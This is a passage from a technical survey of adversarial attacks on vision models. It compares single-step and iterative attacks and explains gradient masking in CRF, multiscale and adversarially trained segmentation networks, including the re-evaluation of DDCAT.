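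Before fine-tuning, 20 steps remove 37.8 more points of accuracy than one step does, but afterwards they remove only 4.1 more. The fine-tuned network is harder to break, but one step does nearly as much damage as an attacker can. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the small gap directly to the lower curvature.

That is plausible, but fine-tuning changes a network in many ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate curvature. They also trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial images. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. So reducing curvature makes a classifier more robust. They don't report FGSM results for these networks, which would show whether it also closes the gap between single-step and iterative attacks.

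Qin and colleagues provide slightly more direct evidence by training CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on γ. When they strengthened the attack, these networks lost 2.18 points of accuracy, while adversarially trained ones lost 5.64. The weaker attack already used many steps, so this evidence about FGSM is also indirect.

A similar difference in curvature appears on larger images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares the loss between two random points in the box with a straight-line estimate, on 10,000 ImageNet images. The average squared error was about a hundred times smaller in two robust classifiers than in an ordinary one, so a typical error was perhaps ten times smaller.

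### Why many outputs could make the gradient turn more

In a classifier, curvature from the softmax is often harmless to FGSM. Singla and colleagues proved that when a classifier is very confident and has many classes, its Hessian has essentially one direction of curvature, nearly parallel to the gradient. Perturbing the image then lengthens the gradient but barely changes its direction. In their test on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, including the Hessian made little difference when confidence was high but could make a large difference when it was low.

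This result no longer holds for a segmentation network, which adds up the losses of many pixels. Even if each pixel's gradient keeps its direction and changes only in length, different pixels' gradients point in different directions and lengthen by different amounts as the pixels' predictions get closer to flipping, so the direction of their sum changes.

A small example with four pixels, two classes and two input values, u and v, shows the effect. Every margin is a linear function of the inputs, so no ReLU unit switches. Pixel P starts with a margin of 1, and the other three pixels start with margins of 3. Raising u by 1 lowers the other three margins by 2 each and doesn't affect P's. Raising v by 1 lowers P's margin by 1 and raises the other three by 1 each. The budget is 2, and the iterative attack takes sign steps of 0.5.

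| | (u, v) | Margin of P | Margin of the other three | Weight of P | Total weight of the other three | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0 |
| FGSM, or 4 steps | (2, 2) | −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 7 steps | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.87 | 3 |
| 12 steps | (2, −2) | 3 | −3 | 0.05 | 2.86 | 3 |

At the clean image, pixel P is closest to flipping and has more weight in the gradient than the other three pixels combined, so both attacks raise v. They also raise u, which brings the other three closer to flipping. By the time both inputs reach 2, the other three together outweigh P, and the slope of the loss with respect to v has changed sign. FGSM has already taken its only step by then, and only P is wrong. The iterative attack goes on to lower v, and ends with P correct and the other three wrong.

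Here FGSM raises the summed loss by 1.79, so it doesn't overshoot. The rise is larger than the 0.82 estimated from the first gradient because the loss curves upwards. But the iterative attack raises the loss by 8.74. Curvature can therefore make FGSM weak either by cancelling the estimated gain or by creating a much larger gain in a direction that the first gradient doesn't show. The second can happen without any ReLU crossings, and is more likely when there are many outputs with different margins.

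Image size may add to the problem. An FGSM perturbation of n pixel values has length ε√n. For a given gradient length and largest Hessian eigenvalue, the greatest possible linear gain grows as ε√n, while the quadratic term can grow as ε²n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a 1024 × 512 photograph has 1.57 million, so √n is about 23 times larger for the photograph, and the quadratic term could grow by that factor relative to the linear one. This is a worst case, because a different network on larger images may have much lower curvature in each direction.

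For pose networks trained with squared error, the gradient may be a poor guide to a long step when the network is nearly right. At a heatmap point with error r, changing the brightness by a changes the squared error by 2ra + a². If r is small, the linear part almost vanishes. With r = 0.02 and a = 0.5, the linear part contributes 0.02 and the quadratic part 0.25. The appendix to Qin and colleagues' paper gives a more general result, that under squared error a small clean loss limits the gain the gradient can predict. FGSM then chooses its direction from small leftover errors, which may have little to do with where the heatmap is easiest to change. This might help explain why single steps do so little to pose networks, but it is a deduction from the form of the loss, not an experimental finding.

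### What measurements on segmentation networks show

We are also inferring that the summed gradient turns because pixels flip at different times. Agnihotri and colleagues measured part of this directly by plotting how the gradient changed from step to step. In their 100-step attacks on VOC, the gradient kept changing throughout under PGD, and it changed more than under CosPGD. Under SegPGD, the change grew as the attack went on.

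The plots show that the gradient keeps changing after the first few steps, but they don't separate the effect of changing pixel weights from that of ReLU units switching. They also include no classifier for comparison, and part of the change late in an attack may come from the perturbation bouncing back and forth between neighbouring points. Agnihotri and colleagues needed only the step-to-step change to find which attack was the most stable. To explain FGSM's weakness, one would compare the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at the end of the FGSM step.

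Gu and colleagues found that a multi-step attack works less well if its loss includes only the pixels that are still correct. They think this is because pixels that the attack has already flipped become correct again within a few steps once the loss no longer includes them. If so, the direction that flips the remaining pixels partly undoes the earlier damage, much as pixel P recovers in the example. This also suggests that the direction that raises each pixel's loss changes during an attack.

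Curvature can also weaken FGSM by cancelling its gain, and at least one segmentation network shows signs of this. In *Single-Step Adversarial Training for Semantic Segmentation*, Wiens and Hammer (2021) trained a PSPNet on a mixture of clean images and FGSM images with a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7 levels. They then attacked it with FGSM at a range of budgets. On both Cityscapes and VOC, the network scored best at budgets of 0 and 0.03 and worse in between. A longer step in the same direction did less damage than a shorter one, as in the two-variable example beyond t = 0.375. They measured mIoU rather than the loss, but the result is hard to explain if the loss rises steadily along the step.

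Undefended networks don't show this reversal. In Wiens and Hammer's tests, the undefended PSPNet's score fell as the FGSM budget rose. The segmentation and pose results at eight budgets are similar, with FGSM doing more damage as the budget grows, but by less each time. These scores cover whole datasets, so they could hide reversals on individual images. Still, they suggest that on undefended models FGSM mostly doesn't undo its own gains. More likely, it keeps moving in a direction that still does some harm but is no longer close to the best one.

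## Which undefended models hide their weakness from gradient attacks?

When the loss curves strongly, the gradient at the clean image is a good guide only for a short distance. In some models, it is a poor guide from the start, even though damaging perturbations exist nearby. This problem, called gradient masking, mostly comes up in work on defences, because a defence that spoils the attacker's gradients can make a model look robust when it isn't. But some undefended segmentation networks mask their gradients by accident, through a component their designers added for accuracy.

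Most of the undefended networks discussed so far can't have severe gradient masking. Ten PGD steps that follow PSPNet's own gradients bring its mIoU close to zero, which wouldn't happen if those gradients were useless. Milder masking is still possible, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The paper describes three kinds of masking.

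Gradients can vanish or explode in very long computations because they are products of so many factors that they become tiny or enormous. PixelDefend, a defence with this property, cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it. Its designers thought that nobody could usefully differentiate through all of this, and claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 9% by using an approximate gradient.

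Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the model includes a step without a useful derivative or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. A tiny change to the pixel value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this by using the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. This reduced a classifier's accuracy from 50% to 0% at a perturbation budget of about 8 levels.

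Randomised gradients (Athalye and colleagues call them stochastic) occur when the model makes random choices each time it runs, so a gradient computed for one run may not suit the next. The designers of one defence, which randomly switches off units, had tested it only against a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at every step, a method known as expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell to 0%.

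Single-step adversarial training can also produce masking, but the segmentation networks below had no adversarial training.

### A random field on top of a segmentation network

Segmentation networks of the mid-2010s often produced ragged outlines and stray labels, and a common way to clean these up was a conditional random field (CRF). A CRF assigns a cost to every possible label map. A label costs more if the network thinks it unlikely, and every pair of pixels with different labels adds a further cost. In the widely used DenseCRF, the cost for pixels i and j is

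w₁ · exp(−|pᵢ − pⱼ|²/θ_α − |Iᵢ − Iⱼ|²/θ_β) + w₂ · exp(−|pᵢ − pⱼ|²/θ_γ)

where p is a pixel's position and I its colour. The first term is large for pixels that are close together and similar in colour, and the second for any pixels that are close together. Raising the weights w or the bandwidths θ favours smoother label maps. (The appendix by Arnab and colleagues prints the exponents without minus signs, which would make the most distant pixels the most strongly linked.)

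There are too many label maps to compare, so the usual method, mean-field inference, approximates the answer in rounds. Every pixel starts with the network's probabilities. Each round raises a pixel's score for a class according to that class's current probability at the linked pixels, then a softmax turns the new scores into probabilities. The probabilities settle after several rounds.

This procedure tends to make predictions overconfident. Suppose there are two classes, every pixel has a margin of 2 in favour of the correct one (a probability of 88%), and the links to each pixel have a total weight of 3. After one round, the margin is 2 + 3 × (0.88 − 0.12), or about 4.3, and the probability is 98.6%. After two rounds, the probability is 99.3%. It rises because the pixels' predictions reinforce one another, even though the rounds add no new evidence from the image.

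CRF-RNN implements these rounds as extra layers on top of FCN8s, an early convolutional segmentation network, so an attacker can compute gradients through the whole model. Arnab and colleagues suspected that the CRF would resist attacks, because adversarial perturbations look like fine-grained noise and a CRF smooths its output. On VOC, CRF-RNN kept a markedly larger share of its clean mIoU than FCN8s under FGSM and under the untargeted iterative attack.

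But smoothing is a poor explanation. When Arnab and colleagues varied the bandwidths, wider ones did not make the network more robust to FGSM, and narrow ones often did better. Raising the weight w₂ tended to improve robustness, which they report in the appendix but leave out of their conclusion that smoothing has no effect. This result is only weak support for the smoothing hypothesis, because heavier links also make the predictions more confident, as they would in the example above.

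Confidence matched the results better. The average probability of the predicted label was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s. The average entropy was 0.025 nats for CRF-RNN and 0.13 for FCN8s, on a scale from 0 for a certain prediction to about 3.04 when all 21 classes are equally likely. Across many settings of the CRF, the more confident versions kept more of their mIoU under FGSM. That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured confidence on the attacked images, and a successful attack may lower confidence.

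Two other attacks provide stronger evidence of masking. The first was a transfer attack, which normally does less damage than an attack using the model's own gradients. For example, FGSM images computed on a ResNet version of Deeplab v2 left FCN8s with 65.8% of its clean mIoU, while FGSM on FCN8s itself left 28.9%. But FGSM images computed on FCN8s did more damage to CRF-RNN than those computed on CRF-RNN itself. So there were more damaging perturbations within the budget, and CRF-RNN's own gradient didn't lead to them.

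The second was a targeted attack that pushed each pixel towards the class the network considered least likely. Against this attack CRF-RNN was hardly more robust than FCN8s, whether the attack took one step or many. (The paper's discussion says that CRFs give no robustness to "untargeted" attacks, evidently a slip for "targeted".)

The comparison between CRF-RNN and FCN8s isn't perfectly controlled. Arnab and colleagues used a public copy of CRF-RNN but trained FCN8s themselves, so the two models differ in their weights as well as in the CRF. But they got the same pattern when they added a CRF to a Deeplab v2 network they had already trained. That CRF also raised the clean mIoU from 73.9 to 74.9, so a designer would have a good reason to include it even without considering attacks.

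### Small gradients and the sign operation

Arnab and colleagues' explanation of the masking is incomplete. They say that confident predictions produce a small loss, which makes attacks that use its gradient less effective. But FGSM and the iterative attack use only the gradient's signs, which stay the same if every component shrinks by the same factor. Confidence can weaken these attacks only if it changes some signs or turns some components into exact zeros.

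This can happen because computer arithmetic has limited precision. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. If the margin is above about 17, the probability p of the true class rounds to exactly 1, and its factor in the gradient, p − 1, becomes exactly 0.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained small classifiers with a penalty that pushed the units into the flat parts of their response curves. In one of these networks, more than 98% of the gradient's components were exactly zero, and for 97.9% of images every component was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

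| Accuracy (Brendel and Bethge) | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with a stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid network, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid network, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU network, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU network, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge stabilised the gradient by computing it on a copy of the network with less extreme activations, then used the resulting perturbation to attack the original. The attack still took only a single step, so all the apparent robustness it removed had come from numerical problems in computing the gradient. The ReLU network is the closer parallel to CRF-RNN because the saturation was in its softmax.

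Rounding can also affect only part of the gradient. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), standard code returns exactly zero for the correct class's entry once the margin is large enough, but keeps the other classes' entries until the margin is near 88. An attack using this gradient would still push the wrong classes' scores up but would no longer push the correct class's score down, so it could take a full-sized step with some wrong signs.

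Among classifiers, the closest parallel to the CRF result is defensive distillation, which Arnab and colleagues also compare with CRFs. This defence divides the network's scores by a large number T during training, and the network compensates by producing larger scores. After training, T returns to 1, so the scores are very large and the predictions extremely confident. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, tested this defence with T = 30 on a network that distinguished two handwritten digits. FGSM failed on most images, but a targeted single-step attack succeeded.

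With only two classes, the untargeted and targeted attacks should be identical in exact arithmetic. Let p be the probability of the correct class, and let d be the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score. The untargeted attack follows the sign of (1 − p)·d and the targeted attack follows the sign of p·d, which is the same. Katzir and Elovici had expected the attacks to be practically equivalent for this reason. They explain the difference between the attacks by showing that the untargeted gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, while the targeted one doesn't. Since both attacks use only the gradient's sign, the shrinking matters only because the computer can't represent the smaller gradient accurately.

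Rounding errors also affect iterative attacks on classifiers. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analysed these errors and proposed rescaling the scores by the gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy. This made attacks stronger on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, with more than two classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, so the improvement may not be entirely due to smaller rounding errors.

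Greater confidence can also change the gradient's signs without any rounding, because it changes the pixels' relative weights in the summed gradient. For example, if three pixels have margins of −1, 1 and 3, the first is already misclassified, and their weights in the two-class cross-entropy gradient are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.047. If the network becomes more confident and every margin triples, the weights become 0.95, 0.047 and 0.00012. The safest pixel's weight falls from about a fifteenth of the misclassified pixel's weight to less than a seven-thousandth. The predicted labels stay the same, but the attack now follows the misclassified pixel almost exclusively.

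In a segmentation network, rounding is an extreme case of the same effect. A confident pixel whose gradient rounds to zero contributes nothing to the total gradient, but other pixels are still wrong or uncertain, so the total is unlikely to be zero everywhere. For most of Brendel and Bethge's images, it was zero everywhere. FGSM would still change the segmentation network's input by the full budget, but a minority of pixels would determine the direction.

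Arnab and colleagues did not test either mechanism on CRF-RNN. Their other attacks don't show which one is responsible, because both would produce the same results. In the targeted attack, the chosen class has a probability near zero at almost every pixel, so those pixels get a weight near 1 and nothing rounds to zero. FCN8s is less confident than CRF-RNN, so both problems should affect its gradient less.

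The average confidence of 99.1% also doesn't show whether rounding matters. With two classes, a pixel with 99.1% confidence has a margin of 4.7, far too small for rounding to matter. But the average would also be 99.1% if 95% of pixels had margins above 17 and the other 5% had 82% confidence.

Repeating FGSM on CRF-RNN with 64-bit numbers would be a simple way to separate the mechanisms, because it would raise the rounding threshold from a margin of about 17 to about 37. If the network's advantage disappeared, rounding would be the cause. Otherwise, the pixel weights would be the more likely cause, and an attack that weighted all correctly classified pixels equally should remove the advantage.

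Whichever mechanism is responsible, it doesn't by itself explain why one step is weaker than many. The CRF weakened both FGSM and the untargeted iterative attack, and the gap also exists without a CRF. At ε = 8, FCN8s scores 19.9 mIoU after one attack step and 10.0 after ten. Masking could widen the gap if the first small steps made the network less confident and so improved the gradients for later steps, but the CRF experiments don't isolate this effect.

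### Networks that look at several scales

A multiscale version of Deeplab v2 did best against FGSM in Arnab and colleagues' VOC tests. It processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident of the three predictions at each pixel. At ε = 8, it scored 39.2 mIoU under FGSM and 20.9 under the untargeted iterative attack, while the single-scale version scored 27.7 and 13.1. On clean images, the two scored almost the same, at 73.9 and 73.3.

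Perturbations lose much of their effect when the image is resized. The full-size network kept 93.6% of its clean mIoU on FGSM images computed at half size, and lost none on iterative targeted ones. To break the multiscale network, an attacker therefore needs one perturbation that works at three sizes. This is a real difficulty, like having to change many pixel labels at once, and it needn't involve gradient masking.

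A multiscale version of FCN8s shows a slight sign of masking. FGSM on this model left 47.8% of its clean mIoU, but FGSM images computed on the 75% scale alone left 42.8%. The rule of keeping the most confident prediction may not be the cause, even though it lets the gradient pass only through the winning scale and so excludes the prediction that will replace it. Deeplab v2 was about as robust to FGSM when Arnab and colleagues averaged the three predictions instead, which lets the gradient pass through all of them. In Deeplab v2, the multiscale model's own gradient also did more damage than the gradient from any single scale.

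A more recent defence for classifiers also combines several resolutions, and it does cause severe gradient masking. It adds random noise to copies of the image at different resolutions, makes predictions from several layers of the network, and merges them with a rule called CrossMax, which involves sorting. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and applied the resulting perturbations to the original defence. They also averaged gradients over the random noise. With some further refinements, their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11%, compared with 61.8% under a standard set of attacks. They used only 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

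### Transforming the image first

Changing an image's size weakens a perturbation, so other transformations might also weaken it. Arnab and colleagues applied four random transformations to the input of the multiscale Deeplab v2: JPEG compression, blurring, colour jitter and conversion to greyscale. On clean images, these changed the mIoU by about 2% at most. The attack was iterative and targeted, with ε = 8.

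The researchers first computed the attack without the transformation, then accounted for it by averaging the gradient over ten random versions of the image at each step. JPEG compression has no useful derivative, so they treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

| mIoU at ε = 8 (Arnab and colleagues) | Attack ignores the transformation | Attack averages over it |
|---|---|---|
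| JPEG compression | 47.7 | 19.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| Colour jitter | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| Random greyscale | 25.2 | 13.6 |

The ordinary attack left the model at 15.5 mIoU when its input was not transformed. JPEG compression seemed to add 32 points of robustness, but it added only 4 against an attack adapted to it. Colour jitter and greyscale added essentially nothing. Athalye and colleagues got a similar result with input transformations on ImageNet classifiers, where accuracy fell from over 60% for the best defences to 0%.

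The attacker needs to know roughly what transformation the network applies. When the network converted its images to greyscale, perturbations averaged over JPEG compression left it with 50.0 mIoU, twice as much as the ordinary attack did. Perturbations averaged over greyscale, however, worked fairly well against all four transformations.

Averaging also helped when the network did not transform its input. Against the plain network, the attack averaged over JPEG compression reduced mIoU to 11.6 and the attack averaged over colour jitter reduced it to 12.0, compared with 15.5 for the ordinary attack. Even without masking, then, the gradient at a single image may be a worse guide than the average over several slightly altered copies. A single-step attack could also use this average, with about as much computation as ten ordinary steps, but Arnab and colleagues tried it only in the iterative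 attack.

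## How can training make single-step attacks look harmless, and how is this detected?

A conditional random field can mask a segmentation network's gradients by accident. Adversarial training can too, especially with FGSM, which is popular for training because it needs little compute. The trained model may then resist FGSM almost perfectly but still fail against an attack that takes ten smaller steps within the same perturbation limit.

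### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training on an even mixture of clean and FGSM images adjusts the network's weights to lower

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x)))

In the second term, the weights determine both the loss at the perturbed image and the gradient used to create that image. Training can therefore lower this term by making the network robust throughout the ε-box or by changing the shape of the loss surface so that FGSM produces a harmless image, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

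Suppose that t is the share of the budget used along FGSM's direction, and that training has produced the loss

L(t) = 0.1 + 8t(1 − t)

The loss has a slope of 8 at the clean image, so FGSM's linear approximation gives a loss of 8.1 at the edge of the box. The actual loss there is 0.1, the same as on the clean image, and the network gives the true class a probability of 90%. Halfway to the edge, the loss is 2.1 and the probability is 12%. An iterative attack with steps of 0.1 reaches this peak after five steps, but FGSM moves to the edge in one step and misses it.

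### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that FGSM training made their ImageNet classifier more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Robustness can't explain this, because a perfectly robust network would be equally accurate on both.

This effect is called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so its perturbation contains information about that label. For example, in a two-class linear model with weights w, FGSM subtracts ε · sign(w) from every image of one class and adds it to every image of the other. A network that learns to recognise this pattern can infer the label from the perturbation.

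To prevent label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues computed the training attack without the true label, for instance by targeting the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Gu and colleagues mention label leaking as an obstacle to single-step training but don't test for it in segmentation. A simple test would be to compute FGSM from the network's predicted label map instead of the true one. If this did much more damage to an FGSM-trained network than the true-label attack, label leaking would be a likely cause of the difference.

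### Masking and catastrophic overfitting

A network can also defeat FGSM without reading the label, by making its gradient misleading. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM-trained classifiers resisted single steps computed from their own gradients but were more vulnerable to perturbations computed on other networks. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient also made the single-step attack stronger, which suggests the gradient was misleading mainly very close to the clean image.

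Their remedy was to take some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken those perturbations by changing its own gradient, so it is more likely to become robust to them.

In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter tracked robustness epoch by epoch during FGSM training. Robustness to iterative attacks rose at first and then collapsed, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have missed the collapse, which took a single epoch in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 run.

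Wong and colleagues proposed starting each FGSM step from a random point in the box, and stopping training when accuracy against a multi-step attack, measured on a small batch, drops. With a random start, their CIFAR-10 classifier reached about 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8, so FGSM training doesn't always fail.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation. If a pixel's perturbation starts at a random value between −ε and +ε, moves by 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and is then clipped to the same range, its mean square is 0.79ε², provided the sign doesn't depend on the starting point. The typical change is therefore 0.89ε, or about 7.1 levels at ε = 8. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the gradient is accurate. On this account, random starts only delay the collapse until larger budgets.

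Their own remedy adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low gradient alignment. This targets the misleading gradient directly, but it requires more computation because training has to differentiate through the gradient.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training*, also from 2020, Kim, Lee and Lee instead blamed the fixed length of the FGSM step. If every training image is either clean or exactly ε away, training doesn't penalize errors on the images in between. They tried several lengths along the gradient's direction and trained on the shortest step that changed the prediction. In the worst case, this takes as much computation as multi-step training.

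### Does single-step training work for segmentation?

All of these remedies come from work on image classifiers. For segmentation, Gu and colleagues state that single-step training doesn't work well because a single step produces examples too weak to fool the network, but they report no experiment on it. Wiens and Hammer did test it, and report that single-step training can compete with multi-step training if the step length varies.

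Wiens and Hammer trained PSPNet on Cityscapes and VOC in five ways. One network saw only clean images. The other four saw a clean or a perturbed image with equal probability, and differed in the training attack:

- FGSM with a fixed budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 7.7 levels
- FGSM with a length drawn at random between 0 and 0.03 for each image
- the Fast Newton method, a single step whose length depends on the image
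- the basic iterative method (BIM), with three steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.03

The Fast Newton method estimates how far an image is from being misclassified. Let m be the average margin over all pixels, measured against the best wrong class at each. If the margin were linear, a sign step of length ε would lower it by ε‖∇m‖₁. Setting the result to zero gives

ε = m / ‖∇m‖₁

For an average margin of 4 and a gradient norm of 400, the step length is 0.01, or about 2.6 levels. As the network gets more robust, its margins grow relative to their gradients, and the steps get longer. The method needs only one gradient per image and no preset budget.

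The average margin, m, is a crude target for segmentation. It is zero when every pixel is about to change class, but also when half the pixels have a margin of 5 and the other half have −5. If the network already gets an image badly wrong, m can be negative, and the formula then moves the image in a direction that improves the prediction.

Wiens and Hammer tested the networks with ten BIM steps of 0.004, about 1 level each. The score of the network trained with fixed-length FGSM fell quickly as the budget grew, much like that of the undefended network. Training with random lengths made the network considerably more robust, and the Fast Newton method did better still. On Cityscapes, the Fast Newton network scored higher than the BIM-trained one at small budgets and matched it at larger ones. On VOC, the two had very similar scores.

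Training with random step lengths produced a more robust network than training with a fixed length, even though random lengths average half the budget and so should give weaker examples at the start of training. This suggests that weak examples are not the only reason single-step training fails. The fixed length seems to have been a large part of the problem.

The further improvement from the Fast Newton method is harder to attribute to step length, because the method follows the gradient of the average margin, while the FGSM variants follow that of the cross-entropy. The average margin doesn't give extra weight to pixels that are already wrong, so the method may also produce better directions. Training with the Fast Newton direction and random lengths would separate the two effects, but Wiens and Hammer did not try it.

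The two papers' claims conflict less than they seem to, because the papers use different tests and standards. Wiens and Hammer show that their method matches three-step training under a ten-step attack. Gu and colleagues want networks that withstand a hundred steps of about 2.5 levels. Matching three-step training at ten steps is a modest result by that standard, since Gu and colleagues' PGD3-trained network, with the same training budget and step size as Wiens and Hammer's BIM network, collapsed on Cityscapes between ten steps and a hundred.

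Nobody appears to have attacked the Fast Newton network with a hundred steps. It might collapse like the three-step network, or hold up better because its training perturbations vary in length. Wiens and Hammer show that fixed-length FGSM training fails in segmentation as it does in classification, and that varying the length helps against a moderately strong attack.

### The DDCAT defence and its re-evaluation

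Multi-step training can also produce misleading results if the training attack uses few steps. The clearest case in segmentation is DDCAT. *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) introduced this method to make networks robust without losing accuracy on clean images.

DDCAT adds two temporary branches to the end of the network during training, alongside the main branch. The first handles pixels in clean images whose predicted labels change under attack. The main branch handles the other clean pixels and all pixels in perturbed images. The second temporary branch learns to predict which clean pixels are easy to flip. As training goes on, fewer pixels flip, so the main branch handles nearly all pixels by the end, and it is the only branch used after training. The training attack was BIM with three steps, and half of each batch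 was clean.

Xu and colleagues mainly tested the result with up to seven steps of BIM. They reported that going to 10 or 20 steps changed the mIoU by no more than 2.5% compared with six, and concluded that the scores had converged. When Gu and colleagues attacked the published VOC model with PGD at the same budget and step size, its score kept falling:

| DDCAT PSPNet on VOC (clean mIoU about 76) | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
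|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests (BIM) | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Re-evaluation (PGD) | – | – | – | 28.46 | 19.03 | 14.30 | 10.51 |

The original scores are averages over training runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points at six steps, so the two rows may not describe exactly the same network. But a difference between networks can't explain the fall within the second row, where the score drops by 9.4 points between 10 and 20 steps alone.

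The two-step result should also have raised suspicion. Two steps cut an undefended PSPNet from 76.9 to 18.9 mIoU but lowered the DDCAT network's score by only 0.4 points, while four steps lowered it by 28. The test used the same step size as the training attack, so its first two steps closely resembled the start of the attacks the network had trained on. The network may have learned to resist those first steps in particular, much as an FGSM-trained network resists FGSM.

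Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested the published Cityscapes version of DDCAT with longer attacks and with a different loss. Their CIRA+ attack raises the usual cross-entropy while pushing the backbone's output towards a random vector. They also varied the training data. The "half clean" network below is the standard baseline that Xu and colleagues published, and the "no clean" networks were trained only on perturbed images.

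| PSPNet on Cityscapes, mIoU | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| DDCAT, half clean | 71.70 | 28.70 | 14.28 | 0.53 |
| PGD3-trained, half clean | 69.00 | 25.80 | 14.66 | 0.72 |
| PGD3-trained, no clean | 42.47 | 19.01 | 11.32 | 13.79 |
| CIRA+-trained (3 steps), no clean | 54.88 | 18.41 | 11.04 | 12.27 |

The networks trained on half clean images look the most robust under PGD, even with 120 steps. Under CIRA+, they are nearly as weak as the undefended network, while the networks trained without clean images keep most of the robustness they showed under PGD. However, training without clean images makes those networks lose 20 to 32 points of clean mIoU.

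Early in their paper, Halmosi and Jelasity conclude that DDCAT only obfuscates (masks) its gradients. Later they call this a speculative hypothesis, which fits the evidence better. The near-zero scores show that damaging perturbations exist and that PGD misses them. They don't prove that the gradients are at fault, because CIRA+ also uses gradients, but of a different loss. Cross-entropy may be a poor loss for attacking these networks, for instance because it concentrates on pixels that are already misclassified.

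The optimiser is a less likely explanation. CIRA+ uses Adam, which adapts the step for each pixel value, instead of PGD's sign steps. But with Adam and ordinary cross-entropy, DDCAT still scored 12.96 after 120 steps, close to its 14.28 under PGD. Attacking the backbone's output alone reduced the score to 10.89. Only combining the two losses broke the network almost completely.

It is unclear why clean images in training would matter this much. A network trained on both clean and adversarial images may learn to treat them as separate groups and handle the space between them badly, as in the explanation that attributes catastrophic overfitting to a fixed step length. If so, the Fast Newton network could have the same problem, because half of its training images were clean.

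### Do more steps make the attack stronger?

DDCAT's designers could have found the problem by running a longer attack. Athalye and colleagues listed several such warning signs of masked gradients, and most rest on the same reasoning. If a restricted attack does more damage than a less restricted one, the less restricted attack must have missed perturbations it could have used.

An attack with more steps should do at least as much damage as one with fewer. If FGSM beats PGD at the same budget, PGD isn't working properly. Masked gradients can cause this, as can poor settings. Poor settings probably explain why FGSM beat Arnab and colleagues' two-step attack at a budget of 1 level.

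Adding steps mostly shows whether an earlier attack was too short. The longer attack may still miss the worst perturbation. DDCAT passes this check, since its VOC score falls each time the number of steps increases. The half-clean network in Halmosi and Jelasity's tests also passes, and it still has 14.66 mIoU after 120 PGD steps, but another attack of the same length reduces its mIoU to 0.72.

Even when the score levels off, PGD may not have found the strongest perturbation. It may have stopped at a point where its loss no longer rises. Restarting from other random points can reveal some of these cases, but if the loss is a poor guide everywhere, every restart may fail in the same way.

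### Does a larger budget always do more damage?

A larger ε-box contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so the best attack can't get weaker as the budget grows. Running FGSM at several budgets to check whether a network's score ever rises with the budget takes little compute. Wiens and Hammer's fixed-length FGSM network fails this check because it scores better at its training budget than at smaller ones. A tester could have spotted its overfitting without running any iterative attack.

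In the extreme case, a budget of 255 levels lets the attacker replace the image with any other image, including one of a different object, so no classifier can give the right answer. Accuracy should fall to zero or close to it, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

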